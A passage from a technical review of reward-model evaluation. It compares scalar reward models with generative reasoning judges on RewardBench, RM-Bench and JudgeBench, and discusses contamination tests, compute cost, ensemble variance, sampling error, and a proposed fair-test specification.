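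Trained on 1,300 times as many pairs, the scalar model beats the verdict-token mode on all three benchmarks. It is slightly ahead of the reasoning mode on RewardBench and about level with it on JudgeBench. Liu and colleagues weight JudgeBench's four sections equally; weighting them by size gives the scalar model about 71.7%. On RM-Bench, the scalar model is 5.6 points behind the reasoning mode. Its weakness there is style, since it gets 91.9% of the easy pairs right but only 70.1% of the hard ones, in which the wrong answer looks better.

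A reward model trained on the same 26 million pairs, but with Llama 3.1 8B as its base, scored far higher, reaching 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. J1, the reasoning judge with the same base, scored 73.4% on RM-Bench after training on 22,000 pairs. This suggests that data scale and curation can more than close the gap.

The Llama result is puzzling, however, because Llama 3.1 is older than Qwen3 but scored 10.2 points higher on RM-Bench with identical preference data. Zhilin Wang suspected some form of contamination and devised a test using JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions, which include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The test deletes the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which response is right.

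| Skywork model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B, 26 million pairs | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, corrected data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The model in the first row is an experimental release whose training data also included the 14 million discarded pairs, with their labels reversed. It seems to have learned something specific to this template, though its drop differs from the next model's by only about 14 questions. The 26-million-pair Llama model dropped no more than the others, so the test gives no particular reason to distrust that model.

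Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. A later, stricter search that included the responses found no real contamination. Zhilin Wang points out that such filters can miss reworded questions and multiple-choice items with reordered options. He also objected that nobody had shown the models to be useful in training. The current version of the paper answers this objection by reporting that Llama policies trained with the 26-million-pair Llama model averaged 40.9% on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for those trained with the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

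Even if contamination played no part, these scores are weak evidence of transfer. About a third of the 40 million pairs are coding and another 7.5% are mathematics, so RM-Bench and JudgeBench are much closer to this training data than to the data of models trained only on general chat. A developer who can get broad data that covers the target domain may not need transfer.

### Weak baselines and unequal training sets

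The Skywork experiments also suggest that GRAM's discriminative baseline may have been weak. Liu and colleagues trained a separate scalar model on each of dozens of public datasets. The one trained on Unified-Feedback scored 81.1% on RewardBench, 7 points above GRAM's 8-billion-parameter discriminative baseline and about a point above its plain generative model. The runs may differ in base model and in how much of the dataset they used. They probably also differ in learning rate, because Liu and colleagues used a rate of one millionth for 8-billion-parameter models during development, a tenth of the rate in the GRAM experiments. A well-tuned scalar model might therefore have scored much closer to GRAM on RewardBench.

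The same set of runs makes the collapse of Mahan and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model look less typical. A scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained on the same dataset, UltraInteract, averaged 81.3% across RewardBench. If it had scored below 50% on the reasoning section, as Mahan and colleagues' model did, it would have had to average more than 91% on the other three sections, which is unlikely for a model trained on mathematics, code and logic. The training settings, as well as the data, probably contributed to the collapse.

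In some papers, the two kinds of model are trained on very different amounts of data. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminative model on all 317,000 of their text, image and video preference pairs. They trained their generative model by reinforcement learning on 3% of the data, or about 9,500 pairs. If the generative model did better on unfamiliar data, the cause could be that it had less opportunity to specialize, and if it did worse, it might simply have needed more examples. Khalifa and colleagues' verifiers have the same problem, because their training sets differed in size by a factor of almost 90.

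Models trained on the same number of pairs can also receive different amounts of training, because reinforcement learning generates several analyses for every pair. The best remedy is to train both kinds of model at several data sizes and compare the curves. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, and report that the discriminative model was better in distribution and the generative model was better out of distribution.

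### What a verdict costs

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 400. A scalar model reads the prompt twice, once with each response, for a total of 1,200 tokens. A judge that reads a 200-token instruction, the prompt and both responses together also reads 1,200. If it then writes a 2,300-token analysis, about the length of Think-RM's on RewardBench, it processes 3,500 tokens, or 2.9 times as many as the scalar model. With 32 analyses, as in Mahan and colleagues' voting, the total is 74,800, or 62 times as many. The delay grows by more than the token count, because a model reads tokens in parallel but writes them one after another.

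At equal cost, then, a single long analysis by an 8-billion-parameter judge should compete with a scalar model of about 23 billion parameters or with an ensemble of three smaller ones. An ensemble averages the scores of separately trained models. If each model's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ models has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

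With $\rho = 0.6$, averaging three models reduces the variance to $0.73\sigma^2$, and averaging 62 reduces it to $0.61\sigma^2$. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, and adding more doesn't remove the errors they share. If none of the models can solve a problem in one pass, averaging won't help.

The same formula applies to votes from one judge, whose errors are likely to be even more alike. With 32 votes, J1's accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.2 to 61.9% at 8 billion parameters and from 72.9 to 73.7% at 70 billion. With the input length above, 32 votes from the small judge cost as much as one from the large judge when an analysis has 400 tokens, and more when it is longer. The large judge is 11 points better, so extra parameters seem to be a much better use of computation than extra votes. (It also had a newer Llama base.)

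Wu and colleagues' models allow a rough test of reasoning at equal inference compute. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the compute per verdict, and so does adding reasoning if the analysis is as long as the input. The 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning beat the 8-billion-parameter model without it by 3.0 points on RewardBench and by 4.3 on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. With longer analyses, the smaller model would use more compute than the larger one. Size alone seems a poor substitute for reasoning in these experiments, because moving from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the verdict-token mode's score by only 2.6 points on RM-Bench and lowered it by 1.9 on JudgeBench. However, the reasoning mode received an extra stage of training, and neither mode has a scalar head.

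Li and colleagues compared a linear head with a generative judge on the same frozen 32-billion-parameter model. The head needed one pass per response, while the judge generated a written judgment for each pair in both orders. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the judge scored 64.6% and the head 59.9%. This difference is well outside sampling error, but the head was trained only on image captions and altered versions of them, so it was far from the best scalar model possible.

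How much computation helps depends on the questions. Liu and colleagues list JudgeBench results for OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork's scalar Llama model (26 million pairs) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

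More effort adds 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but only 4 or 5 on knowledge and mathematics. The scalar model leads on knowledge, where longer analysis does little to help a judge that doesn't know a fact. The benefit of reasoning also varied by benchmark for the Fast-Slow system, which skipped reasoning when it could and saved 39% of its tokens on RewardBench but only 6% on the harder JudgeBench.

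Inference compute is thus partly a confound and partly how reasoning works. Voting over several analyses can inflate a generative model's score without improving any one analysis, so a fair comparison should account for the extra compute. A single analysis also uses more compute than a scalar score, but extra scalar passes may not give the same improvement. Think-RM supports this distinction, since one long analysis beat 16 short ones that used three times as many tokens in total.

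### Sampling error

Many of the differences in this literature are small enough for chance to matter. Suppose two models each score 80% on 3,000 pairs. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{3000}} = 0.73 \text{ points}$$

If the two scores come from independent samples, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.73 = 1.03$ points, and a 95% interval extends about 2 points either way. A 1.5-point lead on a benchmark the size of RewardBench could therefore be due to chance.

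Comparing two models on the same test pairs is more precise, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ when the scores are close. With $d = 0.2$ and 3,000 pairs, the interval shrinks to 1.6 points either way. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, with $d = 0.3$, it is 5.7 points. This calculation needs each model's answer to each item, which papers seldom publish. Lacking these answers, Li and colleagues had to use the less precise method for their comparison with GPT-4o. Item-level results are public for 1,824 items in RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

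These formulas treat every pair as independent. RM-Bench makes nine pairs from each set of responses, so its effective sample size is smaller than its number of pairs. The formulas also leave out variation between training runs, which only repeated training can measure.

### A specification for a fair test

A test that avoids these problems would look like this:

1. Train a scalar model, a verdict-token model and a reasoning judge from one base on the same pairs, at two or more data sizes. Tune the learning rate separately for each kind, and have the judge learn from its own analyses.
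2. Include the untrained base model as a control, and let it reason before its verdict.
3. Test on held-out data from the training source and on sets that each change one thing: the subject, the source of the prompts, the style or the writer.
4. Search the training data for every test prompt and response, including reworded versions, and report accuracy on the clean items. Write some of the problems after the base model's training ended. New human prompts, like those that Malik and colleagues collected for RewardBench 2, also help.
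5. Report a single analysis separately from votes, and compare the judge with a larger scalar model or an ensemble that costs the same.
6. Use at least 3,500 independent pairs in each test. With $d = 0.2$, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in the gap. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds, and publish every model's answer to every item.
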